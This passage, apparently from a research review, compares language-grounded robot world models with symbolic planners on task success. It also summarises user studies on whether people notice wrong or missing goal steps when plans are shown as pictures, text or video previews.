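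A simulated test used 14 instructions, with five attempts at each. Grounded World Model chose from 16 possible movements, which a separate program had proposed without using the instruction. It chose correctly and finished the task in all 70 attempts. TiPToP, in which a vision-language model writes a symbolic goal, finished 66. V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model that received a goal photograph and chose from the same 16 movements, finished 25, and all its failures came from choosing the wrong object or destination.

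With a real robot arm, Grounded World Model completed 55 of 60 tasks and TiPToP completed 52. TiPToP, the symbolic system, made no mistakes about what the person meant, and all eight of its failures came from planning or carrying out the movements. Grounded World Model twice chose an object close to the right one. These results show that language can guide a world model about as well as it guides a symbolic planner on short tasks, but not how either system would handle an instruction that leaves something out.

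Grounded World Model takes instructions in English but interprets them by comparing two vectors, which a person can't read. Rereading the instruction only shows what the person wrote, not how the robot interpreted it. For "put the mug away", the system has no readable record of whether "away" means the cupboard or the sink, or whether the mug should be empty.

A person can still learn something from a map of the scores. Li, Feng and colleagues drew such maps for a table, showing how the score changes with the position of the robot's hand. When the instruction was to point at the picture of a dog, the best-scoring region overlapped that picture. A similar map of the kitchen might show high scores at both the cupboard and the sink, and the person could then see that the instruction is unclear. But if none of the proposed movements empties the mug, the person could not tell from a map of their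 scores that this step is missing.

It would help if the person could watch the future that the robot predicts, but Grounded World Model predicts vectors, not video. Li, Feng and colleagues tried a version that generated video first and then encoded it, which completed 17% of 288 simulated tasks, compared with 87% for the normal version. That result comes from one video generator, and a better one could narrow the gap.

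A person can correct the system by rewriting the instruction, for example as "empty the mug and put it in the cupboard", which is easier than writing PDDL. But they can only confirm that the new words had the intended effect by looking at the scores or watching the robot.

### Do people notice when the picture is wrong?

No published study seems to have shown people the same wrong goal both as a picture and as a formula, then counted how many noticed the mistake. In the closest experiments, people write instructions or judge plans and videos.

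Mahadevan and colleagues asked ten people to instruct a robot in four simulated kitchen tasks, once by editing pictures and once by typing steps in English. They turned off the captions and other language features for the picture version. The averages per task were:

| | Pictures | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 111 seconds | 364 seconds |
| Errors of all kinds | 2.26 | 2.55 |
| Missing steps | 1.26 | 2.00 |
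| Confidence that the robot would understand (out of 7) | 6.42 | 4.71 |

The difference in total errors wasn't statistically significant, but people left out significantly fewer steps with pictures. This is the best evidence that pictures might help people notice an omission. One participant compared typing the steps to "playing a game of blindfolded chess", because they had to remember where everything was. Participants were much more confident with pictures, but they still made more than two errors per task.

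The comparison favoured pictures, as Mahadevan and colleagues acknowledge. People had to type every step, which a symbolic goal doesn't require. They also knew what the finished task should look like and created the instructions themselves, so the result doesn't show how well they would have checked a model-generated picture.

*PerceptTwin* (2026) comes closer to testing whether people can check a goal. Participants predict whether a robot's plan will succeed after watching either a simulation of the plan or a point-cloud video of the scene. Some of the plans run smoothly but end in the wrong state, as they would if the goal were wrong. Participants can also misjudge a plan for other reasons. In one plan, a one-armed robot picks up a mug before opening the fridge, which most people could do, but the robot then has no free hand for the door. The study compares two kinds of video and has no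 condition with a symbolic goal.

Previews can also show people the consequences of a choice in their own work. *Foresee* (2026) tested generated previews with 24 people who were painting digitally, playing a game or making cocktails. At two points in each task, the choice of method changed the intermediate results but not the final goal. A preview of a robot's plan could similarly show that the robot would leave a plate on the floor for a minute, which neither the symbolic goal `(in mug cupboard)` nor a picture of the final scene would show.

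For *MIND-V* (2025), 30 volunteers with technical backgrounds watched generated videos of robots and chose the best one for each task, considering whether it followed the instruction, had plausible physics and had a clean picture. Because a single vote covered all three criteria, a clean, plausible video that followed the wrong instruction could win, and the result wouldn't show whether anyone had noticed the mistake.
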